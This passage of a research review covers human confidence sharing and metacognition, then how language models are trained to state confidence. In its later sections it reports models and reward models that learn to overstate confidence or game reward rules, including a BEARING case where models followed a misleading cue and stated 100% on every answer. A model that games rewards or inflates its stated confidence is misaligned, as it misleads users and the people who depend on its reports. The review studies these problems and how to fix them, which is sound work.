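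When people do rate their confidence with numbers, they tend to move towards each other's level, which psychologists call confidence matching. In the experiment that established it, as Blanchard and colleagues describe it, partners answered separately and saw each other's answers and ratings, and the answer with the higher rating became their joint decision. Their ratings became more alike than those of people working alone, and more so when they got feedback.

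Matching makes sense if the partners are equally good. Suppose one habitually says "90%" and the other "60%", although both are right equally often. The rule will always select the first partner's answer, and the pair will gain nothing from the second. Once their average ratings match, who gives the higher rating on any question is more likely to depend on what each of them saw.

If the partners are not equally good, matching gives the worse one too much influence. For the partners with sensitivities of 1 and 0.3, if matching leads the weaker one to express 1.5 times as much confidence as the evidence warrants, the pair's sensitivity in the confidence model falls from 0.92 to (1 + 1.5 × 0.3)/√(1 + 1.5²), or about 0.80. Since people match without much insight into who is better, they can mislead each other about which of them that is.

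Discussion also brings partners' confidence ratings closer together. In the experiment by Blanchard and colleagues, the gap between partners' ratings shrank by 6.8 points after they saw each other's ratings and by 5.8 points after they talked, but by only 0.3 points without contact. Yet among pairs that talked, those whose ratings converged more did not gain more accuracy. Among pairs that only saw each other's ratings, more convergence went with larger gains in accuracy for some types of pair, but this relationship was not reliably stronger than in pairs with no contact.

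### Private and public confidence

People who match a partner's confidence could be changing how sure they feel or only how sure they say they are. Friedemann, Bang and Yeung tested this in *Normative and Informational Confidence Matching*. Online participants made judgments, such as which of two boxes contained more dots, and rated their confidence from 50% to 100%. They worked in turn with two partners whose answers a computer generated. Both partners were right about 80% of the time, but one averaged 67% confidence and the other 92%.

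In one session, participants got no feedback and earned money for accurate answers and well-calibrated ratings. A partner's confidence was then a useful clue to how hard the task was. In another session, they got feedback on every trial, and the more confident answer counted for both partners. They had a reason to match each other's confidence, because otherwise the more confident partner would make nearly all the decisions.

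On a third of trials, participants could look at an easier version of the picture before giving a final answer. They did this more often when their first answer was wrong, so Friedemann and colleagues used it as a measure of private confidence.

Participants matched their partners in both sessions. In two experiments, with 29 and 59 people, their ratings were about 7.5 points higher with the confident partner when the more confident answer counted, and about 5 points higher when it did not. Their ratings were only about 5 points higher on right answers than on wrong ones, so changing partners affected stated confidence at least as much as being right or wrong did. Matching changed people's calibration but not their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, which stayed at an AUROC of about 0.66 with either partner.

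When the more confident answer counted, people seemed to change only the confidence they reported, not how sure they felt. For the same rating, such as 75%, they asked for a second look less often with the unconfident partner than with the confident one, which suggests they were privately surer. Without feedback or a joint decision, people who gave the same rating behaved the same way with either partner, as expected if their feelings had changed along with their ratings. The direct evidence that feelings changed is weaker. People tended to look again more often with the unconfident partner, but the difference was not significant in either experiment (p = 0.09 and 0.10).

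Bang, Ershadmanesh and colleagues (2020), in *Private–public mappings in human prefrontal cortex*, looked for this separation in the brain. They scanned 28 people who judged whether a cloud of dots was moving left or right. On each trial, participants then learned which of four simulated partners they had and reported their confidence on a six-point scale. The partners were as accurate as the participant but differed in how confident they usually were. The more confident answer became the group's decision, so to earn the most money, participants had to overstate their confidence with some partners and understate it with others.

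Participants reported more confidence when the motion was clearer and when their partner was usually more confident, and the two effects were additive. To estimate how confident a person would have been without a partner, the researchers fitted a statistical model to an earlier session and set the partners' influence in it to zero. Activity in the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex, a region on the inner surface of the frontal lobe, tracked this private confidence first and the reported confidence a few seconds later. The lateral frontal pole, at the front of the brain towards the side, was more active when the partner was unusually confident or unconfident, which is when participants had to adjust their reports most.

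Bang and colleagues conclude that this region helps turn a private feeling of confidence into a report suited to the listener. If they are right, people whose confidence ratings closely follow their accuracy may just translate their feelings into ratings more consistently than others, without having better insight. But the brain data are correlational, and private confidence was estimated with a model. Bang and colleagues also leave open whether the region does anything special for social reports, since neighbouring areas help people switch between rules in tasks with no social element.

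### Overstating confidence, and paying for it

In these experiments, both partners wanted the same thing, so overstating one's confidence could help the pair. Outside the laboratory, speakers and listeners often have different interests. Bang and colleagues give the examples of a politician who doubts a policy but defends it with great confidence to win votes, and an employee who is certain that the manager is wrong but says so tentatively. Speakers have good reason to misstate their confidence. Friedemann and colleagues point to studies in which an adviser's confidence best predicted the adviser's influence.

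If everyone sounded certain all the time, listeners would learn nothing from confidence and would ignore it. One explanation of why this doesn't happen is that confidence is a kind of commitment. By saying "I'm certain", a speaker gains influence now but risks losing more reputation if the claim turns out to be false.

Suppose that, compared with hedging, sounding certain gains a speaker 1 unit of reputation if the claim proves right and costs 4 units if it proves wrong. If the probability of being right is p, sounding certain pays only when

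p × 1 > (1 − p) × 4

which means that p must be above 80%. Listeners can then take "I'm certain" to mean at least 80%, even from a selfish speaker. If nobody ever checks the claim, the cost disappears and it always pays to sound certain.

This makes the pairs who talked without feedback in 2010 a special case. They shared confidence accurately even though neither partner could check the other's, but they had no reason to mislead each other. Where interests conflict, listeners have to keep track of whom to believe. Some evidence suggests that they do. Shea and colleagues report that people acting as jurors take into account how confident a witness is and how well the witness's confidence has matched the facts.

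### From benefit to function

The experiments on pairs give good support to the modest claim that explicit metacognition plays a part when people coordinate successfully. The 2010 results don't count as a prediction of the theory, because Shea and colleagues already knew about them when they proposed it.

The benefit is much weaker evidence for the bolder claim that the ability evolved for cooperation. If it had evolved purely to help people control their own behavior, they could still put their confidence into words, and the experiments would have had the same results.

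Pairs can also benefit without putting confidence into words. In *Haptic communication optimises joint decisions and affords implicit confidence sharing*, partners did the odd-patch task with handheld devices that moved a cursor left or right. When they disagreed, they had to move one cursor together, and each could feel how hard the other was pushing. They expressed confidence through the force and timing of their movements. The pairs outperformed their individual members and reached agreement about five times faster than pairs who talk. A joint benefit is therefore not evidence that partners reported their confidence explicitly. The experiment doesn't show that implicit metacognition is enough, though, because the partners may still have been conscious of how sure they were.

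Sharing confidence may also benefit the pair without benefiting the speaker, and the speaker's benefit is what matters if the ability evolved. A hunter who admits to a poor view of the rabbit helps the group to eat, but may lose influence over the next hunt. Sharing confidence honestly would benefit the speaker only where people shared what they gained or remembered who had misled them.

Evidence that the ability is specially suited to communication would support the bolder claim more directly. The best candidate so far is that people adjust their confidence reports to different partners, which would be useless to someone with no audience. But people adjust how they say almost everything to suit the listener, so this skill may belong to communication in general. Evidence that explicit confidence does little for people who work alone would support the theory more strongly.

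## Do people also use explicit confidence to control their own thinking?

People often act on their confidence without telling anyone about it. A student who isn't sure she has learned a chapter reads it again, and a man who doubts he will remember his pills leaves them next to the alarm clock. The main objection to Shea and colleagues' theory is that explicit confidence seems useful even to someone who never shares it.

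The strength of the objection depends on what makes these people act. It might be an unconscious signal, like the one that presumably keeps the rat waiting. Shea and colleagues expect such signals to guide people all the time. It might be the conscious feeling of doubt, in which case explicit metacognition would have a function within the individual. Or putting the doubt into words might itself change what people do. Most experiments find that people who report low confidence behave more cautiously, which is consistent with all three explanations.

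### Looking again

Confidence is hard to separate from accuracy because people are usually less sure when a task is harder. If they look for more information on hard trials, they may just be responding to the difficulty. Desender, Boldt and Yeung (2018) found a way around this problem in *Subjective Confidence Predicts Information Seeking in Decision Making*. In their kind of task, people see eight coloured shapes and say whether the average colour is closer to red or blue. The task can be hard because the average is nearly halfway between the two, or because the shapes vary a lot in colour.

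The researchers matched the two kinds of difficulty so that people were right equally often, but people were less confident when the colours varied. In an experiment with 20 people, they were also more likely to ask for more information before answering when the colours varied. A preregistered replication with 50 people gave the same result. So confidence predicts whether people look for more information even when accuracy is the same.

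*A Postdecisional Neural Marker of Confidence Predicts Information-Seeking in Decision-Making* (Desender, Murphy and colleagues, 2019) used the same task to find the brain signal behind the choice. Its 15 participants saw the shapes for 200 milliseconds and gave a quick answer. On 75% of trials, they could then give up one point to see an easier version. A right final answer earned five points and a wrong one lost five, so correcting a wrong answer gained ten. A second look was therefore worthwhile only if it raised the chance of being right by more than 10 percentage points, and someone more than 90% sure should never have taken one. To choose well, people needed some estimate of their own accuracy. On average they looked again on 43% of these trials, but individuals ranged from 2% to 94%.

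Participants rated their confidence at the end of each trial, after deciding whether to look again, so the rating can't have caused the decision. Recordings of electrical activity at the scalp suggest that the two share a cause. The researchers trained a classifier to tell high from low confidence on the remaining 25% of trials, in which people had no chance to look again. The same classifier then predicted, better than chance, when people would choose to look again on the other trials. It worked with activity from about 350 to 700 milliseconds after the first answer, even after the researchers removed the effects of difficulty from the recordings.

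This is good evidence that people use an internal sense of confidence to control their own decisions, but it doesn't show that the sense has to be explicit. As in the earlier study, these 15 people looked again more often when the colours varied, yet their ratings were no lower (p = 0.57). With so few people, that may be chance, but in Friedemann, Bang and Yeung's experiments with simulated partners, people's decisions to look again also didn't always match their ratings.

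Confidence can also change how people approach their next decision. In *Confidence Is the Bridge between Multi-stage Decisions* (2016), people made a series of judgements about moving dots, and their confidence in one judgement affected how they traded speed against accuracy in the next. The final analysis included only three people, though each came for 10 to 15 sessions.

Misplaced confidence can stop people from seeking information they need. *Metacognition and diagnostic decision-making* (2026) describes an experiment in which people diagnosed diseases from written scenarios. Those given a little knowledge asked for further information 15 percentage points less often than those given none, and 22 points less often than those given more.

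### Setting reminders

Leaving the pills by the alarm clock is an example of cognitive offloading, which means using a physical action to make a mental task easier. *Confidence guides spontaneous cognitive offloading* (Boldt and Gilbert, 2019) studied it with 363 people online. On each trial, participants had to drag ten numbered circles to the bottom of a box in order, except for three that had to go to the left, the top or the right. An arithmetic question in the middle made these exceptions harder to remember.

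For the first ten trials, people had to rely on memory. After that, at the start of a trial, they could move each special circle close to the edge it would have to go to. The experimenters explained this trick to 188 people and left the other 175 to discover it. To keep the second group from feeling that moving circles was cheating, they had everybody practise "charging" the circles by dragging them over a battery.

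People used reminders for a net 53% of special circles when they knew about the trick and 39% when they had to think of it themselves. These figures subtract the ordinary circles that people moved early, presumably by mistake. Across both groups, people moved 83% of the special circles correctly from memory and 88% when they could set reminders.

Before the first phase, participants rated how many special circles they expected to get right. People with lower ratings later set more reminders, even after Boldt and Gilbert controlled for how well they had actually remembered. In the group that did not know the trick, the standardised coefficient was −0.38, meaning that people whose confidence was one standard deviation lower used reminders about 0.38 standard deviations more. The coefficient was −0.21 in the group that knew the trick.

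Here the report came before the behaviour, so it could have been a cause. But the experimenters asked everyone for ratings, so we can't tell whether people would have behaved differently without them. A general trait could also explain the link, if cautious people both rate themselves low and like reminders. Boldt and Gilbert mention an earlier experiment in which people's confidence in an unrelated perceptual task predicted how many reminders they set, which makes this explanation more plausible.

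Even so, this experiment is harder to explain by implicit metacognition alone than the one with coloured shapes. The task was new to the participants, nobody told them when they made an error, and half of them had to invent the strategy. They had little chance to learn by trial and error that doubt was a reason to move a circle.

A second set of ratings also suggests that people were making plans. Just before the second phase, participants again predicted how well they would do, and this time the more confident people set more reminders (0.22 and 0.54 in the two groups). Boldt and Gilbert think that people who had already decided to use reminders expected to do better because of them. If so, these participants were reasoning about their own memory and what would help it, which is the kind of reasoning system 2 does.

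In *A role for metamemory in cognitive offloading*, people learned word pairs and could ask for a hint when tested. Confidence was again a main influence on whether they asked. The more confident people were that they would remember, the less they thought a hint would help, so they seem to have been weighing its benefit.

Badly calibrated confidence can also impair people's control of their own thinking. Boldt and Gilbert's participants rated themselves at about 75% in the first phase but got 83% right. *Get the unbalance right* (2026) notes that people tend to offload more than they need to. Cleo, the overconfident speaker from earlier, could control her own thinking well because she knew her own scale. But someone who doesn't know that they underrate their memory will set reminders they don't need.

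### Are bets better than ratings?

If explicit metacognition is for telling others and implicit metacognition is for controlling oneself, people might judge their chances of success better by acting on them than by describing them. *Implicit manifestation of prospective metacognition in betting choices enhances its efficiency* (Nagamura, Onishi and colleagues, 2025) tested this prediction with 204 participants. They heard a sequence of seven tones and, three seconds later, another sequence, and judged whether the two matched.

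Before the second sequence, 100 people rated how confident they were that they remembered the first one. The other 104 placed a bet. The safe bet earned one point for a right answer and none for a wrong one. The risky bet earned two points for a right answer and lost one point for a wrong answer. After answering, everyone rated their confidence on a five-point scale.

The two groups were right equally often, but metacognitive efficiency was higher for the early bets than for the early ratings. The size of the advantage was very uncertain, but its direction was clear. Nagamura and colleagues suggest that putting confidence into words may add a step where errors can occur, or that fear of losing points may make people judge themselves more carefully.

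The two groups answered different questions, which weakens the comparison. The bettors judged whether they would be right, while the others judged whether they remembered the first sequence. Someone can remember a sequence well and still be fooled by a second one that is nearly the same. Efficiency measures how well a judgement predicts right answers, so the bettors' question suited it better.

The bets themselves are also hard to interpret. If p is the probability of a right answer, the safe bet earns p points on average and the risky bet earns

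2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1

The risky bet is therefore better whenever p is above 50%. Even a guess is right about half the time, so someone who cared only about the score should have taken the risky bet on nearly every trial, and the bets would have carried no information about confidence. The bets may have varied partly because the experimenters told participants not to stick to one option.

A bet like this is also not implicit in Shea and colleagues' sense. A person who chooses between two payoffs, under instructions to maximise a score, is probably thinking consciously about the chance of being right. The explicit ratings that people gave after answering were also more efficient in the betting group, perhaps because thinking about the bet helped them to judge their answers. The experiment shows that the way researchers ask for confidence affects its quality, but it provides little evidence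 about whether explicit confidence evolved for a different purpose. Even if explicit confidence is for sharing, there is no obvious reason to expect it to be worse, because listeners need accurate confidence too.

### Children who know that they don't know

Implicit metacognition may also have social uses, which complicates the proposal's split between private implicit metacognition and social explicit metacognition. Young children seem to use a sense of their own ignorance in dealing with other people well before they can describe it.

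Heyes and colleagues cite a paper by Goupil and colleagues (2016) whose title gives its finding, *Infants ask for help when they know they don't know*. Asking for help is both control and communication, because the infant solves its own problem by getting someone else to act. *Growing Communicators* (2026) reports that, outside the laboratory, toddlers sought information or help in just over 8% of their interactions with caregivers, or about five times an hour. Not every request is a sign of metacognition, since a toddler may ask for a toy simply because it is out of reach. Requests are stronger evidence if children make them more often when they don't know the answer.

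Kim, Paulus and colleagues (2016), in *Young Children's Sensitivity to Their Own Ignorance in Informing Others*, tested three- and four-year-olds in two ways, varying how much each child knew about what was in a box. The children were fairly accurate about their own ignorance when they had to decide whether to inform another person about the contents, but they tended to overestimate their knowledge when asked directly what they knew. How often they made uncertain gestures while informing the other person also varied with how much they had been able to find out.

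A child who keeps quiet because she doesn't know is doing something like what a language model does when it abstains, and she can do it without describing her own state. So these children already use metacognition socially before they can put it accurately into words. This makes it harder to equate implicit metacognition with private metacognition, but it fits the idea that the explicit skill develops from dealing with other people.

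Deciding whether to speak may simply be easier than answering a question about one's own knowledge. Researchers could check this by giving the same children a private choice, such as guessing what is in the box for a large prize or taking a small prize for certain. If the children chose as accurately in private as they do when informing someone, the presence of a listener would not explain their accuracy.

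### Differences between cultures

Heyes and colleagues report that students in the United States, Australia and New Zealand express more confidence in their decisions than students in Japan, Hong Kong and Taiwan. Some cultures may teach people to sound modest without making them feel less sure, but brain imaging suggests that this is not the whole explanation. When people assess themselves, a region at the front of the brain that is important for metacognition is more active in westerners than in people from less individualistic cultures.

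Van der Plas and colleagues (2022) found that students in Beijing had higher metacognitive efficiency than students in London. Manners are a less likely explanation for this difference, because sounding more modest does not make someone better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The result suggests that culture can affect the monitoring itself, though better monitoring would help people both alone and in company.

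### Confidence as part of thinking

Shea and Frith, who had worked together on the 2014 theory, later gave confidence a large role in private thinking. *The Global Workspace Needs Metacognition* (2019) starts from the theory that information becomes conscious when it enters a "global workspace", where the brain makes it available to many processes at once, including reasoning, planning and speech. Shea and Frith argue that everything in the workspace comes with some indication of how reliable it is, such as a degree of confidence.

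Their reason is that the workspace brings together information from very different sources. When someone wonders whether to shake a stranger's hand, one system in the brain estimates how easily the hand can be reached and another estimates whether the stranger expects it. Confidence gives such different estimates a common measure.

A simple case shows the benefit. Suppose a visitor's impression of the stranger's face makes her 80% sure that he expects a handshake, while a vague memory about local customs makes her 60% sure that he doesn't. If she ignores confidence, the two thoughts cancel out. If they are independent and she had no view beforehand, she can multiply the odds:

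(0.8/0.2) × (0.4/0.6) ≈ 2.7

This gives a probability of about 73%, so she should offer her hand. Pairs who share their confidence benefit in much the same way, and Shea and Frith say the argument about pairs "applies equally" within one person.

This weakens the argument from access, which assumes that ordinary learning can handle the signals inside one person's head. The workspace can combine pieces of information that a person has never experienced together, so the person has had no chance to learn how to handle the combination. Confidence available throughout the workspace would help a person thinking alone about a new problem. It would also be ready to report, because speech also draws on the workspace.

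Shea and Frith argue mainly that keeping track of reliability would be useful. They accept that a mind could reason without it, and claim only that it would reason less well. They also accept that confidence has a social function, and note that people adjust the confidence they report to the situation. Still, the paper makes it less plausible that private uses of confidence came later as a side effect, as the 2014 theory suggested. If confidence helps system 2 work well, solitary thinkers had a reason to develop it before anyone shared it with others.

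### Telling origin from present use

Private use today is compatible with a social origin. People learn to read from others and then mostly read alone. Meditation is a closer example, because a tradition passes on the technique but each person practises it on their own mind. Heyes and colleagues describe an experiment that randomly assigned people to mindfulness training or to advice on nutrition. Those who learned to meditate became better at judging their own memory. Heyes and colleagues can therefore accept both functions and still claim that people acquire the skill socially, though private use does challenge the evolutionary claim.

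Researchers could test whether explicit confidence controls behaviour now by keeping people's working memory busy while they decide whether to look again or set a reminder. If busy people's reminders no longer followed their doubts, but they still slowed down after typing errors, explicit confidence would have been controlling the reminders. To test whether reporting confidence matters, researchers could ask only half of the participants for ratings and compare how the two halves behave.

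Testing whether explicit confidence has a social origin requires evidence about which use came first. Heyes and colleagues expect children's metacognitive development to vary with how often their parents say things like "Are you sure?" Researchers could follow the same children in shared and solitary tasks. If children began to use reportable doubt to plan alone only after they had learned to talk about it with others, that would support a social origin. If they used it to plan alone first, regardless of how much their parents talked about certainty, that would be evidence against a social origin. Neither result would settle the evolutionary question, because children need not acquire abilities in the order the species did.

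## What is a language model trained to communicate when it states its confidence?

A language model's stated confidence can reflect how people talk or what they like to hear, as well as how likely its answer is to be right, because each stage of its training rewards something different. The model first learns phrases such as "I'm fairly sure" by imitating human text. Developers then train it to give answers that people like, and some later train its confidence statements directly. Researchers can study these stages, but they can't go back and check whether early humans shared their doubts before using them to plan alone.

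### Imitating human talk

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token in an enormous collection of writing. It therefore learns to use phrases like "90% sure" where human writers would use them. Pretraining doesn't check whether the answers marked this way are right 90% of the time.

Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, counted expressions of confidence in several kinds of text. The number 100 appeared very often in newspaper articles, frequently in quotations from people who were absolutely certain. The number 50 was much more common in books and Reddit comments than in scientific papers. Expressions that were common in these texts also tended to be common in the answers of six commercial models, with rank correlations of 0.33 to 0.53. Ulmer and colleagues couldn't tell whether the developers had trained the models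 on these particular texts, so these correlations are only suggestive.

A comparison between languages gives better evidence. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, put about 7,500 multiple-choice questions to three models in five languages and asked for a confidence phrase with each answer. They showed GPT-4o five confident and five uncertain examples in each language. It got 77% right in Japanese and 76% in Mandarin, but 59% of its Japanese phrases were weak ones, like "I think", while 80% of its Mandarin phrases were strong. Its accuracy can't explain this difference. Linguists have found a similar difference between human speakers of the two languages.

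Models also express confidence differently depending on the audience. Ulmer and colleagues gave the six models the same 250 trivia questions while asking them to play different roles, such as an employee trying to impress the boss or a citizen addressing a monarch. Without a role, most models either left out their confidence or expressed it only in words or only in numbers. When they addressed a monarch, they almost always expressed uncertainty, often in both words and numbers.

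People also adjust their confidence reports to their partners, but in the experiments by Friedemann, Bang and Yeung, their ratings separated right answers from wrong ones equally well with either partner. The quality of the models' reports did change. Their calibration error reached as high as 44%, and their use of strong and weak phrases ranged from matching right and wrong answers perfectly (a score of 1) to the exact reverse (−1). That scale exaggerates the differences, because a model can reach an extreme with very few hedges. For example, a model that hedged on two wrong answers and no right ones would score 1, even if it confidently gave fifty other wrong answers.

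If a model had its own confidence scale, a listener could still learn it. Cleo's "80%" always meant that she was wrong, so anyone who knew her could use it. Liu, Zong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation*, looked for such scales in seven models. Within each dataset, they measured how often answers containing a given confidence phrase were right, then checked whether that figure held for other questions. It was off by about 8 points on average for new questions from the same dataset and by 18 points for questions from other datasets.

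Even the order of the phrases changed, so a phrase that went with more accurate answers than another on one dataset often went with less accurate answers on the next (the average rank correlation was only 0.21). The more accurate models were more consistent. The researchers also criticize the models for almost never using a phrase that marked answers as less than 10% likely to be right. This criticism is weaker, because six of the seven datasets offer between two and five options, so a blind guess on those datasets is right at least 20% of the time.

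### What human raters reward

Developers next train the model on example conversations. Ulmer and colleagues examined 10,000 examples from each of four public collections. In three of them, phrases that strengthen a claim outnumbered phrases that weaken it, although many phrases could have been counted as either.

Many developers then use reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare answers and say which they prefer, and the developers train a reward model to predict these preferences. They then train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. If people prefer answers without hedges, the reward model will learn to give hedged answers lower scores, and the language model will learn to leave hedges out.

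Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, found signs that this happens. Models rarely stated their confidence, and when they did, they more often used a strengthening phrase than a hedging one. The tendency was weaker in models that had not gone through preference training. Reward models scored plain statements higher than strengthened ones and gave hedged statements negative scores, so a language model would score best by not mentioning its confidence at all.

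The problem persists in newer reward models. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five, including the one that led a public ranking. They put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of some answers. A sensible reward model would rank plain right answers first, then hedged right answers, then hedged wrong answers, and plain wrong answers last. All five scored plain wrong answers higher than hedged wrong ones. When only the right answer was hedged, the models' accuracy at picking it fell by 22.6% on average.

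Fein and colleagues partly fixed this without retraining. They found the direction in a reward model's activations that separates hedged answers from plain ones, much as Kumaran and colleagues did for confidence, and removed it. Each reward model then favoured plain answers to questions it could judge correctly and hedged answers to questions it got wrong. So the reward models already had some information about which answers were doubtful, but the penalty on hedges had hidden it.

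Removing the unwanted direction worked less well when the researchers attached "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to the answers. A good reward model should prefer "high" only when the answer is right. In one model, the removal raised the correlation between the model's preferred label and correctness from 0.18 to 0.39. In another, it lowered the correlation from 0.35 to 0.13, presumably because the direction also carried useful information. The researchers tested only reward models, so they don't know how much overconfidence language models learn from them.

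In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) found that reward models favoured answers with high confidence scores regardless of quality, and that language models trained with these reward models became overconfident in their statements. They reduced calibration error either by adding explicit confidence scores to the reward model's training data or by adjusting each reward by comparing it with the average of earlier ones. With either change, the language models performed about as well as before.

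Ulmer and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which preference training made models' stated percentages better calibrated but their token probabilities less well calibrated. Some other studies have found that preference training harms confidence reports. The results may differ because the researchers tested different models and asked for confidence in different ways.

Fixing one fault might also make another worse. Reward models often favour long answers, so some developers penalise length. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that this penalty removes hedges because they add length, but does not test this directly.

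Preference training teaches a model to communicate, because the reward depends on how an answer looks to a reader. It encourages a model to express doubt only if readers prefer answers that express it, or can catch the mistakes that the doubt would have warned them about.

### Paying for honest confidence

Some developers instead reward the accuracy of the confidence statement itself. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of being right. One way to judge its stated confidence is the Brier penalty, which is (q − o)², where q is the stated confidence and o is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the chance of being right is p, the expected penalty is

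p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The first term on the right doesn't depend on what the model states. The second is zero only when q equals p, so the model does best by stating its true chance of being right. Any rule with this property is called a proper scoring rule.

The table compares this with a reward for being believed, which gives 1 point whenever the listener accepts the answer. The comparison assumes that the listener accepts the answer with probability equal to the stated confidence.

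| Stated confidence | Expected Brier penalty | Expected reward for being believed |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.24 | 0.60 |
| 80% | 0.28 | 0.80 |
| 95% | 0.3625 | 0.95 |
| 100% | 0.40 | 1.00 |

When a model has a 60% chance of being right, the Brier penalty favours stating 60% confidence. The reward for being believed favours stating 100%, and would do so even if the chance were only 6%. Real listeners also give the model an incentive to state high confidence. Zhou and colleagues found that people relied on 4% of answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 72% of those that began "I'm fairly confident it's" and 96% of those that began "I am certain it's".

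A penalty that looks fair can still reward exaggeration. If the penalty were the plain distance between q and o, without squaring, a model with a 60% chance of being right would have an expected penalty of 0.48 if it stated 60% but only 0.40 if it stated 100%. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) points out that some published training methods use rewards that aren't proper scoring rules. One uses the distance between the stated confidence and a smoothed measure of accuracy, which avoids the problem only to the extent that the smoothed measure is close to the true chance of being right.

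Even a proper scoring rule can backfire if nothing else counts. A model could give an answer that it "knows" is wrong, state 0% confidence and pay no penalty at all. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, solve this by adding 1 point for a right answer. If the model states its true chance p, its expected reward is then

p − p(1 − p) = p²

This grows with p, so the model should give the answer most likely to be right. With a 60% chance, the honest answer scores 0.36 on average and the deliberately wrong one scores 0. Some proper scoring rules don't work here. The logarithmic score, for example, penalizes a right answer by −ln(q) and a wrong one by −ln(1 − q), so the expected penalty for an honest 60% is about 0.67. Subtracting this from 0.6 leaves −0.07, so the deliberately wrong answer would score higher.

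A simpler approach is to reward the decision to answer. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, gave models 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −λ for a wrong answer. Answering has a higher expected score than "I don't know" only when the chance of being right is above λ/(1 + λ). If λ is 4, the threshold is 80%, the same as for the speaker who risked four units of reputation to gain one. If λ is 100, which they suggest for medical diagnosis, the threshold is 99%. This is closer to training in control than the Brier penalty is, because the model has to act on its chance of being right, while the Brier penalty rewards an accurate report whether or not the model uses it.

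### Training the report

Damani and colleagues tested their reward on Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba. The model reasoned through a question, gave an answer, discussed its uncertainty and stated a confidence. Each of the 20,000 training questions required combining facts from two paragraphs. The researchers removed one or both paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked the information it needed.

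For comparison, they trained the same model in the usual way, with 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, which doesn't penalize guessing. They also trained a separate classifier to judge that model's answers, and computed the model's confidence from its token probabilities. The table shows the results on the training task and the averages for six other datasets. Lower calibration error and higher AUROC are better.

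| Source of confidence | Calibration error, training task | AUROC, training task | Calibration error, other datasets | AUROC, other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model before this training | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Usual training, stated confidence | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Usual training, token probabilities | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| Usual training, separate classifier | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
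| Training with the Brier penalty, stated confidence | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The Brier penalty nearly eliminated miscalibration on the training task while barely lowering accuracy (62.1%, against 63.0% after the usual training). It also improved discrimination, whereas the training by Wang, Luo and colleagues improved calibration without raising AUROC. Discrimination may have improved because the missing paragraphs were easy to notice, so the model could learn to lower its confidence whenever the text didn't contain the answer. That can't be the whole explanation, because AUROC was also 0.68 on the other datasets.

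The reward mattered more than having the model discuss its uncertainty. Skipping the discussion raised the newly trained model's calibration error only from 0.03 to 0.09, and adding it lowered the conventionally trained model's error only from 0.37 to 0.34. The newly trained model still made large errors on unfamiliar questions, where its average calibration error was 0.21. On those questions it also gave high confidence to several answers that couldn't all be right, so their probabilities added up to more than 100%.

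In a similar experiment on mathematics, the separate classifier distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than the trained model did (an AUROC of 0.78 against 0.67). So even after training, a model's own report isn't always the best guide to whether its answers are right.

*ConfTuner* (2025) and *RL-ARC* (2026) build on the same idea. *ConfTuner* applies a Brier-style penalty to the probabilities a model gives to each possible confidence rating, and proves that the best strategy is to put all the probability on the rating closest to the true chance of being right. *RL-ARC* also uses the confidence the model states while reasoning.

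Including confidence in the reward isn't enough by itself to ensure calibration. *BEARING* (2026) trained models to identify the speaker in a conversation. One reward was meant to improve calibration by penalising confident answers that contradicted the direction of the sound. The models learned to follow the direction instead of lowering their confidence, and ended up stating 100% on every answer. Their calibration error was therefore the same as their error rate, 35.5%, compared with a calibration error of 38.5% before training. The penalty depended on the direction of the sound, so a model could avoid it by agreeing with that clue even when it was misleading.

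### Training with a listener

Rewarding a model for being believed can work if the reward also depends on whether its answer is right. In *LACIE*, Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) trained three models using a simulated listener, another model that accepted or rejected each answer. The training favoured right answers that the listener accepted and wrong answers that it rejected. It covered tone and detail as well as explicit statements of confidence, since a long, authoritative explanation can also make an answer sound certain.

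The trained models were better calibrated to the simulated listener, and their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones more clearly. After training on trivia, they were also much more truthful on a test about common misconceptions. They said "I don't know" more often, although nobody had trained them to.

A simple version of this reward shows why it might improve discrimination more than calibration. Suppose the speaker gains 1 point when the listener accepts a right answer and loses 1 when the listener accepts a wrong one. If the wording persuades the listener with probability a, and the answer is right with probability p, the expected reward is

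a × p − a × (1 − p) = a(2p − 1)

A speaker that learns only from whether the listener accepts its answers should be as persuasive as possible when it has a 60% chance of being right, and as unpersuasive as possible when it has a 40% chance. It has no reason to sound moderately confident. Real training is messier, because the listener has its own doubts and the speaker can't control its wording perfectly, but the speaker may still learn to express only high or low confidence when the listener needs the degrees in between.

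This training most resembles Shea and colleagues' account of explicit metacognition, because it shapes confidence reports by their effect on someone else's decision. Like a reputation, though, the resulting calibration may not carry over to a different listener, since the speaker has learned what convinces a particular one.

### Reporting the model's own certainty

All these methods compare stated confidence with the facts. Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, also compare it with the model's own certainty, which they estimate from how consistent its answers are when it is asked the same question several times. If a model always gives Sydney as the capital of Australia, a faithful confidence report would be close to 100%, though a report calibrated to the facts would be low.

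The training rewards faithful confidence, along with right answers and ordinary calibration. It also asks the model to predict how faithful its confidence statements are. Suppose a response contains four sentences and the stated confidence is close to the model's own certainty in three of them, so that its faithfulness is 0.75. If the model predicts 0.5, its self-judgement scores

Z = 1 − (0.5 − 0.75)² ≈ 0.94

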